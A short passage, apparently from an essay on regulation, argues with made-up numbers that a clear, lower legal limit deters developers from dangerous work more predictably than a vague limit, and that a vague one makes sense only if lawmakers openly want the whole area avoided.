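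Lawmakers who want developers to stay well away from dangerous work can set a lower, clear limit instead of relying on fear of a vague one. If both developers expected to pay the penalty in full, a clear limit of 37 would stop them both at 37, while a vague limit centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 30 would make them both abandon the work. The vague limit makes more sense if lawmakers have no idea which limit would be safe and would rather nobody worked in the area, but they could then say so openly and list the harmless work that may continue.
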